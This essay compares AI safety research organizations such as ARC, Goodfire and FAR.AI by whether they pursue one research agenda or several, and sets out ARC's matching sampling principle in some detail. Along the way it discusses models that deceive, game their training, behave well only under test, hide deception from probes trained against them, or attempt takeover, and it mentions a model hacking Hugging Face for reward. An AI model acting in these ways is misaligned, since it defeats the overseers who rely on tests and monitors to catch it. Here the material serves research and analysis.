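# Single-agenda and multi-agenda AI safety research organizations

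## What it means for an organization to have one agenda or several

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers work on it at large AI companies, universities, government institutes and a growing number of independent organizations, many of them nonprofits. Some of these organizations put nearly everyone on a single line of research, while others run several at once.

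The staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work, describe the aim as training models to be helpful and honest, whereas a badly trained model might manipulate and deceive. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems far more capable than people. Paul Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that part of the difficulty is that developers can only penalize the bad behavior they catch. A model trained that way may learn only to avoid the penalty, and in tests it could behave just like a helpful and honest one. Models already detect when someone is testing them. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

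Researchers also can't run the experiment that would decide the question, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. They have to use judgment to choose what to work on, and their judgments differ. The founders of Resolution, a large nonprofit that opened in 2026, plan to try many approaches at once and admit that they know of none that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

### The terms

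A *research agenda* is a line of research with a stated problem, a method, and a reason to think that success would make AI safer. In debate, for example, the problem is that people cannot easily judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. The method is to train two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The reason to think this would help is that a lie should be harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent.

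A *bet* is the uncertain claim that must be true for an agenda to succeed. Debate works only if ordinary training leads to honest play, and Resolution's founders point out that the method is useless if safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them. The founders of Timaeus, a small research institute, stated their bet unusually plainly when they launched it in 2023. They wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They thought this would be worthwhile if many of the important structures form in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the course of learning. They did not know whether this was true, and made finding out a priority.

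A *single-agenda organization* depends on one agenda for its staff, money and reputation. A *multi-agenda organization* runs several agendas at once and could survive the end of any one of them. It is also a *federated organization* if its research directors choose their own direction and staff, as Resolution's are meant to.

A *portfolio* is a set of agendas chosen together so that the others can still succeed if one fails. Debate plus a mathematical theory of learning would be a small portfolio, since debate might work even if the theory failed. *Correlated bets* tend to fail together because they rest on a shared assumption. Christiano's example is that many researchers are looking for ways to adjust training so that models generalize well, and all of their methods fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up.

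Correlation between agendas can greatly reduce the chance that at least one succeeds. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If ten agendas each had that chance and succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each has an independent 20% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. Adding more agendas that depend on the same assumption can't raise it above 50%. Apart from Christiano's 10%, these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

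*Rebalancing* means moving people, money or computing power from one agenda to another. For example, a director might respond to a disappointing result on lie detection by reassigning two engineers to work on attacking model safeguards. In a *pivot*, the organization replaces its main agenda with a different one. A *spillover* is a benefit that work on one agenda brings to another. For instance, research of ARC's kind has produced conjectures in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) that specialists working on something else might be able to settle.

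### One agenda or five?

These definitions leave a practical problem, which is that the number of agendas depends on how finely one cuts. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a catalogue of the field, treats ARC's work as a single agenda with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers. One of those researchers, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, divides the same work into five ingredients:

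- estimators that predict a network's behavior from its internal weights, without extrapolating from sample runs
- tools that spot structure as training adds it to the network
- a way to handle messy real-world data
- a definition of the behavior to aim for
- an optional detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons

The estimators can be divided further by type of network, and the researcher thinks academics from different fields could each work on one part. The work can also be grouped more broadly, since ARC's staff regard all of it as the most promising approach to a larger agenda, which they set out in an earlier report on eliciting latent knowledge (roughly, extracting information that a model has but may not include in its answers).

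Four of the five ingredients form a chain rather than a portfolio, in which one success would be enough. The structure-spotting tools exist to improve the estimators, and without good estimators there is no figure for how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and so nothing to train against. A failure at any link stops the whole plan, so each extra link adds risk.

Timaeus is harder to classify. It started with two directions: the study of development during training, and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss landscape, the surface that gives the model's error at every setting of its parameters. Looking back on 2024, Timaeus's staff wrote that they had "diversified our research portfolio". They now worked on near-term safety problems, on reading the structure inside models, and on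 shaping that structure through training data, with results expected on different timelines. These projects reflected different guesses about when the theory would be useful and for what, but they all depended on the theory being right.

The two original directions are somewhat separable. As the staff noted, one can study development without using the theory, and vice versa. Timaeus would have lost part of its program if important structures turned out not to form in phase transitions, and nearly all of it if singular learning theory turned out not to describe real networks.

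Goodfire, a research company in San Francisco, has made a much wider bet, on the whole field of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It has many methods and uses for them. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's hallucinations (fluent false statements) and found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by analyzing the internals of a biological model. The company could replace a disappointing technique, but not the conviction its staff say they all share, that interpretability is the most important technical problem of their generation and that they might solve it.

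### A test for a single bet

A better test than counting projects is to find the claim on which most of an organization's projects depend and ask whether the organization would still have work to do if that claim proved false. If it wouldn't, the organization has one agenda, however many projects it runs.

The test needs two restrictions. First, the claim should be one that other serious researchers don't rely on. Every organization here depends on the claim that technical work can make AI safer, so that claim can't distinguish them. Second, "work" has to mean safety work already under way, because clever people can always find something new to do, and that would be a pivot.

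Legal form and funding are relevant to the test because they affect who could keep an organization going after a failure. ARC is a tax-exempt charity under US law, according to Charity Navigator's *Alignment Research Center*. Its past donors include Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which recommended $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant and a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that handles money for a new one. It had about $2.5 million for 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), so it probably supplied more than half of that year's funding.

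Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and OpenAI has since explored buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, won more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists a mixed group of funders without singling one out. Resolution has a much larger grant from one funder, which *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides into $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

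| Organization | Legal form | Main funder | Agendas | Claim each depends on | Work left if it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Nonprofit | Donors, among them Open Philanthropy in 2022 | Mechanistic explanations of neural networks | Explanations of a network's behavior exist, and finding them is not much harder than training the network | No |
| Timaeus before 2026 | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | Singular learning theory, with several uses | The theory describes large networks well enough to help steer them | Very little |
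| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Venture capital; B Capital led the February 2026 round | Interpretability, by many methods | People can understand a model's insides well enough to control it | Commercial work, perhaps; little safety work |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Several, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences | Attacks on safeguards; detecting deception; safety cases; technical governance | Differs by agenda. For deception: detectors still work after developers train against them | Yes |
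| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | British government | Testing advanced models; alignment research, including debate | Differs by agenda. For debate: training reaches honest play | Yes |
| Resolution | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving, sole funder at the start | A subset of scalable oversight (debate and its relatives), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and model personas | Differs by agenda. For learning theory: the mathematics shows when in training to intervene | Yes, unless theory in general fails |

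The "yes" in the last row is less secure than it looks. Resolution's agendas can fail separately, and the final list depends on which directors join. But its founders want all of the agendas to use theory, with heavy help from AI, to reach higher confidence than experiments alone can give. They say no theory-minded nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. If theory had nothing useful to offer at that scale, much of the portfolio would fail at once. FAR.AI's agendas probably share an assumption too, that what researchers learn by attacking and probing today's models carries over to more capable ones. An organization that passes the test has more than one bet, but the test doesn't measure how correlated those bets are.

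### The organization's spread and the field's

How many agendas one organization should have is a separate question from how many the field should have, though people often use an argument about one to settle the other. Ten single-agenda organizations with different agendas give the field more agendas than ten multi-agenda organizations that all pursue the same four.

Resolution's founders complain that safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. A dozen small institutes could address that as well as one large one, so the complaint doesn't by itself justify pursuing several agendas in one organization. The founders have separate arguments for doing so. They say that researchers who talk every day find connections they would otherwise miss, and that a single organization can spread the cost of security and give funders one large place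 to put their money.

Christiano largely shares the complaint. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups and thinks that methods for shaping how models generalize are likely to fail together, as are methods for containing bad behavior. Yet he has returned to ARC, which has one agenda. He reasons that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some would succeed and the risk would fall a great deal. On this view, ARC doesn't need to diversify because the field does. This is reasonable, but it relies on someone else to ensure that the other projects exist and differ from one another, which ARC's director cannot arrange.

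A funder can support several agendas even if each of its grantees pursues only one. Coefficient Giving, under its present or former name, appears in four of the six rows above, so it already holds such a portfolio. The UK AI Security Institute can also use grants to support several agendas. Its Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program with partners in several countries, and two of the recipients work at Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute. Grants like these widen the range of research in the field without giving the institute's own staff another agenda to run.

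### Several at once, or one after another

An organization can also pursue several agendas over its lifetime, one at a time. ARC's staff expect to keep working on their present kind of problem until they become more pessimistic about solving it or the organization grows enough to branch out. ARC has run two lines of work at once before. METR, now a separate organization that tests AI models, began as a project called ARC Evals, according to *Paul Christiano*, METR's profile of its former adviser.

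Pursuing several agendas at once guards against having chosen the wrong one. Pursuing them one after another helps only if the researchers discover a failure early enough to try something else. Christiano thinks ARC does well here because its agenda is now specific enough that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months. If superintelligence is as close as Resolution's founders think it may be, an organization that needed three years to find out might get only one attempt.

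## The case for one bet: ARC and Goodfire

### Christiano's argument for a backup plan

Christiano returned to lead ARC even though he thinks it will most likely fall short of its main goals. His argument in *Returning to ARC* starts from the 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down. In reply to a reader, he clarified that a method has broken down when developers can't use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

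Christiano doesn't expect most current research to help in that case. Methods for shaping how models generalize are likely to have failed together. Monitoring works only while people can recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out, and nobody knows when they will lose that ability. Better tests could reveal the problem, but developers would then need a way to fix it, and the available methods are the ones that have already failed. Developers could also slow down, which Christiano expects to delay the problem by months or years, though he thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not.

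AI systems could do some of the research during the delay. But he worries that their conceptual work may still be "slop" optimized to look good in the short run, and that the few people able to judge it will be busy with emergencies. So he wants some researchers to do the conceptual work beforehand.

Christiano wouldn't count on a real breakdown to show researchers what to fix if they wait. AI in 2026 looks much as he guessed in a 2016 essay, and he expects even less change between now and broadly superhuman AI. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models) to earn reward is already doing a small version of what a model would do if it tried to take over the US government.

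He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce takeover risk by only a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of success would give roughly that figure if, to use made-up numbers, success would halve the risk and half of ARC's chance depends on doing the work now. The reduction would then be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5% of the risk. This would be a very good result for a group of perhaps ten researchers if the 10% is anywhere near right, but the 10% is a guess by the person running the project.

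Christiano also offers what he calls one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He finds it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, and that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. Someone worried about that outcome should improve the existing methods. His argument for having an ARC therefore doesn't extend to having the whole field imitate it.

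The reader who prompted Christiano to define a breakdown thought that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) in settings loosely associated with good behavior, and that no technique now in use has a chance of scaling further. Christiano thinks these techniques are more likely to scale, but he didn't pursue the point. If the reader is right, a breakdown is much more likely than Christiano thinks, and the case for a separate backup plan is stronger.

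### Do explanations exist, and can anyone find them?

ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and turn the predictions into a better loss function, the score that training is designed to minimize. Christiano says the plan rests on two big bets.

One bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Someone who simulates billiard balls might be surprised to find them gathering at one side of the table. Christiano argues that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the cause, and their calculations then roughly agreed with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks neural networks are the same sort of thing as the billiard table, only far more complex. They look like an exception because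 people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem by running it, but nobody can calculate the rate from its weights. Christiano still thinks the bet is very likely to be right.

The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, now finds much more complicated behaviors, and ARC's researchers hope it can find the explanations too. Christiano thinks the history of mathematics gives some reason for optimism but puts the odds below even. That history may be weaker evidence than it looks, since mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some hope of understanding.

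A backup plan is useful only if it can work when the main plan fails. One reader thought ARC's agenda clearly belonged with the other attempts to shape how models generalize, which would make it much less useful as a backup. Christiano accepts the label but says ARC's approach differs. Other researchers train a model to do well on the training data, then adjust the details of training and hope the model also behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to estimate what the model would do in situations that can't be staged in a laboratory, and train directly on that estimate. Christiano says this method would probably still work even if capable models always learn to game their training.

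This seems right but incomplete. He also mentions a closely related approach, the more ambitious kind of interpretability research, and says people should judge the two in the same way. If networks have no structure that anyone can extract with reasonable effort, both approaches fail.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers have turned these bets into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls having trouble designing concrete experiments from ARC's earlier work on getting models to report what they know. By the time of the visit, the staff had organized their research around the new principle.

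ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple safety scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, an AI system that reads another model's output and labels it catastrophic or not. They search for inputs that lead the model to catastrophic outputs, then train the model to produce fewer of these outputs. To do this, they need to know how often catastrophic outputs occur. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs. If these are very rare, the count is almost always zero and the developers learn very little.

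Now suppose they look inside the detector and see that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds in one case out of a million, and the structure of the model shows that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30 years at a billion runs per second. Estimating each condition separately would take about a million runs per condition, or three thousandths of a second in all. These are minimum figures, because a million runs produce only about one hit per condition. Estimating each condition to within 10% would take roughly a hundred times as many runs, but direct sampling would need a similar increase.

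This shortcut assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, and multiplying their probabilities would understate it by a factor of a trillion. Real networks are full of dependencies, so an estimator needs an account of them, which ARC's researchers call an explanation. They don't expect people to understand this explanation, which could be as large and baffling as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it.

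Stated roughly, the principle is that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's weights there is an explanation not much longer than the list of weights, such that the estimator, given the explanation,

- takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor
- has an average squared error no larger than sampling's
- is "mechanistic"

The first two requirements can be stated exactly. For any ε, the estimator must be at least as accurate as the average of 1/ε² random runs, and take about the same time. That average has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. If ε is 0.01, for example, averaging 10,000 runs gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

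ARC's researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that an estimator may never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes n bits of input, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly zero, because it has found a hundred ones and no structural reason to expect more.

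The sampling method would be right in everyday cases, but it would completely fail to detect a model that behaves well only when someone tests it. Under ARC's rule, good behavior in tests isn't evidence about untested cases until something in the network's structure explains it. If the network always outputs 1, ARC's researchers expect that a short explanation exists, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

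They have an intuition for why this should be possible. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might be expected to output 1 half the time but actually do so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect this gap with about 10,000 runs. The gap is too large to be chance, so it must have a cause. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator checks the 1,024 cases.

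The second case also shows why the claim is only that an estimator can *match* sampling. If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, knowing about the 10 bits helps only a little. ARC's researchers hope that an estimator that is never worse than sampling will be much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. They haven't shown this, and the safety application depends on it.

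An explanation could satisfy the principle as stated by simply containing the answer, so ARC's researchers require the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because a short explanation can't list all the answers in advance. An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle adds that every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that runs alongside it and takes about as long. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. The basic version corresponds to Christiano's safer bet and the stronger one to his riskier bet.

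### How one conjecture organizes an institute

Before ARC had the principle, its researchers wanted to make mechanistic estimates but had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. Now they can test whether their estimates beat sampling on any type of network. In 2025 they beat sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating the share of space that lies on the correct side of many randomly placed boundaries.

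They also believe they have solved the problem for multilayer perceptrons (a simple type of layered network) with random weights. Their algorithm starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations, and estimates statistics for each layer in turn, through to the output. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center calls the result one of the crown jewels of the approach.

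Winer adds that the work is easy to divide, so one academic can extend it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, while another works on abstract computers. Several recent ARC posts follow from the conjecture. One launches a public contest to improve the estimators, and another extends the methods to a wider class of problems.

A shared standard is probably the best thing about having a single agenda. Researchers can use each other's progress, and everyone can see when progress stops. They can also agree on when to give up. Christiano, for example, says ARC is prepared to abandon a method if it doesn't scale as well as training itself.

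However, ARC is still very far from explaining the models Christiano eventually wants to explain, which have trillions of parameters. Networks with random weights have no learned structure to explain. For trained networks, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on one narrow case, in which the network has two layers of weights and only the second is trained. Christiano says that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, including one with 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone.

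### What ARC still lacks

Winer openly says that much of the plan is missing. Of the five ingredients it needs, the estimators are the furthest along, while the tools for spotting structure are much less developed. ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that its researchers fully understand, and Winer writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

Cryptography poses another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's researchers plan to get around this by watching the structure form during training. In practice, they would need an AI company's cooperation to run their method alongside its training run.

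Another gap is that the estimators assume a known distribution of inputs. Researchers can't deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so they have to measure it. Winer argues that this doesn't defeat the purpose, because training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and may have optimized it to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the outside world in that way. Researchers can therefore rely on samples of real-world data as long as they don't rely on samples of the model's behavior. ARC has spent very little time on this problem, though it now looks like a set of bounded technical questions.

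Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. An estimator needs a mathematically defined target that distinguishes making the world better from making the user think it is better. ARC's researchers won't be able to test ideas about this for years. The optional fifth ingredient, a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is the least developed. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, Winer can't begin to describe how it would work, and work on it is mostly on hold.

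### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical that the agenda could work. His later critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, predates much of what Winer now considers central, but it raises basic problems that are not specific to one version of the plan.

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" will continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, so within the network this is a brute fact about the training data. Researchers who accept some brute facts need a rule for which ones to accept. Without one, they could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, when that is the behavior they need to explain.

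A procedure that searches for deep explanations could also spend its effort in the wrong place. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The procedure could then use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model responsible for deceiving people. Matolcsi knew of no plan for preventing this.

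Explanations that appeal to someone's goals raise a further difficulty. People often explain events this way, for example by saying that food appears in a shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. If an AI is guarding a diamond, we could similarly explain the camera images by saying that the AI is good at making the cameras show a diamond. But that explanation fits both an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

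Christiano answered after returning to ARC. He now says that ARC aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, allowing no brute facts. Its methods should be able to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than one could by playing out many games.

ARC's researchers allow brute facts only about the data, and they look for the simplest sufficient ones. A method that prefers simple facts could accept "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a model, but it wouldn't adopt "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The researchers also no longer plan to choose what to explain. They want a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all of its learned structure, and they rely on the estimator's running time to handle the unstructured details.

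Christiano mostly concedes the point about goals. If an aligned AI builds another AI, ARC's method gives no guarantee about the new one, and the first AI would face the alignment problem much as people do now.

These replies deal well with where to draw the line, but less well with the difficulty. They replace a vague problem with a clear but extremely hard one, and Christiano admits that the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious. A clear problem is still an improvement for a single-agenda organization, because its researchers can tell whether they are failing. Matolcsi no longer felt close enough to the work to judge Christiano's update. Matolcsi had thought that the ambitious plan's chance of success was much lower than the 10 to 20% colleagues usually gave it, but that the attempt might well produce some useful technique.

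A reader of Christiano's announcement raised a different objection, that alignment isn't a property of a model. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on what the manager meant, who else the action affected and whether circumstances had changed. Understanding the employee's brain completely wouldn't be enough to answer that question, just as understanding a network completely wouldn't be enough to determine whether it is aligned.

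An earlier exchange about chess shows how Christiano would probably respond. Developers using ARC's tools would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. The tools would never report that a model "is trying to take over". This avoids defining human intent, but it fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Christiano acknowledges the gap and says that some philosophical work remains.

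### Goodfire: one expertise, several markets

Goodfire's researchers have made a similar bet on understanding neural networks, but they sell what they learn along the way. Goodfire lists B Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt among the investors in its February 2026 round. The Information reported that Anthropic is also a backer, and that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

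The company's platform has two main uses. One is "intentional design", finding the parts of a model that produce a behavior and changing them, or monitoring them once the model is in use. The other is scientific discovery, since some specialized models now outperform human experts in fields such as molecular biology and may have learned things that no scientist knows.

In an early demonstration of the second use, Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, and his coauthors extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. The Alzheimer's biomarkers came from a model that the company Prima Mente built from epigenetic data (records of chemical marks that affect how genes work). Goodfire's other partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology institute unrelated to ARC.

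Researchers use much the same expertise to help a company with an unreliable chatbot as to help a biologist studying cells. They break a model's internal activity into parts and work out what each part represents. The company pays them to change some of the parts, while the biologist wants to use the parts to learn about cells.

Inspecting other companies' models may be a third market. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that will work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

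This gives Goodfire several possible sources of income that all depend on the same bet. Demand from hospitals and demand from AI companies can rise and fall separately, but both would shrink if people turned out to be unable to understand large models well enough for the knowledge to be useful.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

McGrath sets out the plan for intentional design in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026. In ordinary training, developers can't choose which lessons a model takes from its data. A model trained on math solutions written in the voice of a pirate gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers can break a single training update into parts with labels such as "pirate speech", and they want to let developers keep the math and discard the pirate speech. Eventually another AI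 system, guided by a written constitution, might make these choices for every piece of training data.

Simply deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. A similar problem arises with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a deception probe, the model may stop deceiving, or it may represent deception in a way the probe can't read. Critics worry about the second outcome, which would leave developers with a model that is still dangerous and a broken detector.

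McGrath agrees that naive versions fail like this, but argues that better ones can keep working. When Goodfire's researchers trained a language model to hallucinate less, they ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. This probably helps because the model in training can change only what it writes, not how the frozen copy represents it. The method kept working over billions of tokens (words or word fragments) of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

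That is encouraging, but hallucinations are a fairly easy case. People can check many factual statements without looking inside the model, so the researchers had a good chance of noticing if the probe failed. With a model that hides its intentions, a probe might be the only evidence they have of those intentions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed using interpretability as a test set, meaning a check on the finished model that played no part in making it. The larger objection is that if developers also use interpretability during training, a good result on the check might mean only that the model has learned to satisfy it. McGrath calls this "a real tension" and suggests using different tools for the two jobs. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while developers can use much slower and more thorough tools for a single examination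 before release. McGrath's main hope for the slower tools is AI agents that investigate other models.

The suggestion is sensible, but it depends on the tools failing in different ways. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how different they can be. If a model learned to violate that assumption, the training tools and the examination could both miss the violation. McGrath also says all the proposed solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

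This dispute also applies to ARC, although its work is more theoretical, because its researchers want to train models against their own estimates. They require an estimator that a model can't fool, which is one reason they insist that it be mechanistic. Such an estimator would give them a much stronger defense than Goodfire's. But unlike ARC, Goodfire already has methods that run on real language models.

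### Does revenue protect the bet or bend it?

Revenue arguably protects Goodfire's bet. A company with paying customers doesn't have to persuade a foundation every year or two that its theory of safety is still promising. It can also try its tools on real models. McGrath argues that intentional design gives interpretability a meaningful measure of success, namely whether the tools make training produce the desired result. Researchers have long struggled to find good benchmarks for interpretability, so such a measure could help Goodfire's bet more than the revenue does.

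The same measure could also skew the research, because customers pay for results they can see, such as fewer false statements or a more helpful tone. McGrath notes that researchers can make progress on broad traits like these without completely understanding the model, so a company can make money from partial understanding. Detecting a model that conceals its aims may require something closer to complete understanding, and customers can't easily tell whether they have received it. ARC's researchers can spend a year studying networks with random weights, even though no customer would pay for that work.

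Some of what Goodfire hopes to sell could also speed up AI development. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn more from fewer examples, which any AI company would want whether or not it cared about safety. McGrath says Goodfire isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, but others seem to be racing toward one, so it wants to accelerate alignment methods. Still, Goodfire can't easily sell a better way to train models without also helping its customers build more capable ones.

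Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is a more immediate test, since Goodfire is to assess OpenAI's models and OpenAI has considered buying it. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so the company has at least anticipated the problem. The assessors also depend on OpenAI for access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that access looks much narrower than Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called the assessors credible but agreed that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

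So far there is little sign that revenue has pushed safety work aside. In June 2026 Goodfire published research on detecting when a model recognizes that it is being evaluated, which is useful for safety but probably won't bring in much revenue. Altman was interested in the company partly for its basic research. During the talks he paid particular attention to the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

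A sale of Goodfire could change this far more quickly than customers would. Its researchers might get more computing power and access to better models, but they would become one team in a large company, whose managers could move them to other work. Investors who bought shares at a $1.25 billion valuation would have good reason to accept an offer at four times that, whereas ARC is a charity and has no shares to sell.

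## The case for a portfolio under one roof: FAR.AI and government institutes

### Too big for a professor, too unprofitable for a company

ARC and Goodfire each depend on one large claim about neural networks. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI in 2022 and now runs it, was more worried about promising ideas that nobody had the staff to test. Gleave saw a few agendas running at scale, mostly interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many other, very different ideas each had only one researcher or a team of two or three, and Gleave thought many of these could grow if an institution supported them.

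Gleave granted that the larger organizations benefit from focusing on their own agendas, but argued that good ideas went untested when all of them did so. He also granted that FAR.AI had no agenda in the usual sense, which made it hard for outsiders to summarize. The lack of an agenda also makes FAR.AI hard to judge. A funder can ask ARC's researchers whether their estimators beat sampling yet, but has no similar question for people who plan to try many things and keep what works.

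FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its founders offered other researchers "a technical team as a service", according to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* (2022). They would hire, train and manage engineers, then lend them out for free. At first the engineers worked on the agendas of the four researchers in charge: Gleave, Ethan Perez, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. If too many people wanted help, the four would choose the agendas they thought most promising. Open Philanthropy recommended a small grant of $425,800 for Perez's projects on misalignment in language models, and Perez planned to hire four engineers.

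By the end of 2023, FAR.AI's staff did most of the research in-house. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) says they chose agendas that were too large for individual academics or independent researchers and didn't match the interests of for-profit companies. It contrasts this approach with that of other safety labs that bet on a single direction.

Leaders can use the rule to find neglected agendas, but some agendas are neglected because they are bad. So the main argument for one organization is that its leaders can then try several agendas on a small scale and move people to the ones that work. ARC's leaders can't do that without changing the organization's focus. Whether FAR.AI's leaders do it well depends on which agendas they have kept and dropped.

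### What FAR.AI kept and what it dropped

In December 2023 FAR.AI had three focus areas. By late 2026 its *Research* page listed two agendas, one on AI security and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and one on deception. The dated entries on its *News* page show roughly how this changed.

| In December 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robustness: attacks on Go programs, and whether larger models are harder to attack | Grew into AI security and red-teaming, mostly of leading language models |
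| Value alignment: better ways for AI to learn what people want | No longer a listed agenda |
| Model evaluation from outside: tests of behavior | Largely part of red-teaming |
| Model evaluation from inside: interpretability | Mostly deception detectors, with occasional other work |
| Deception: not a focus area | One of the two listed agendas |

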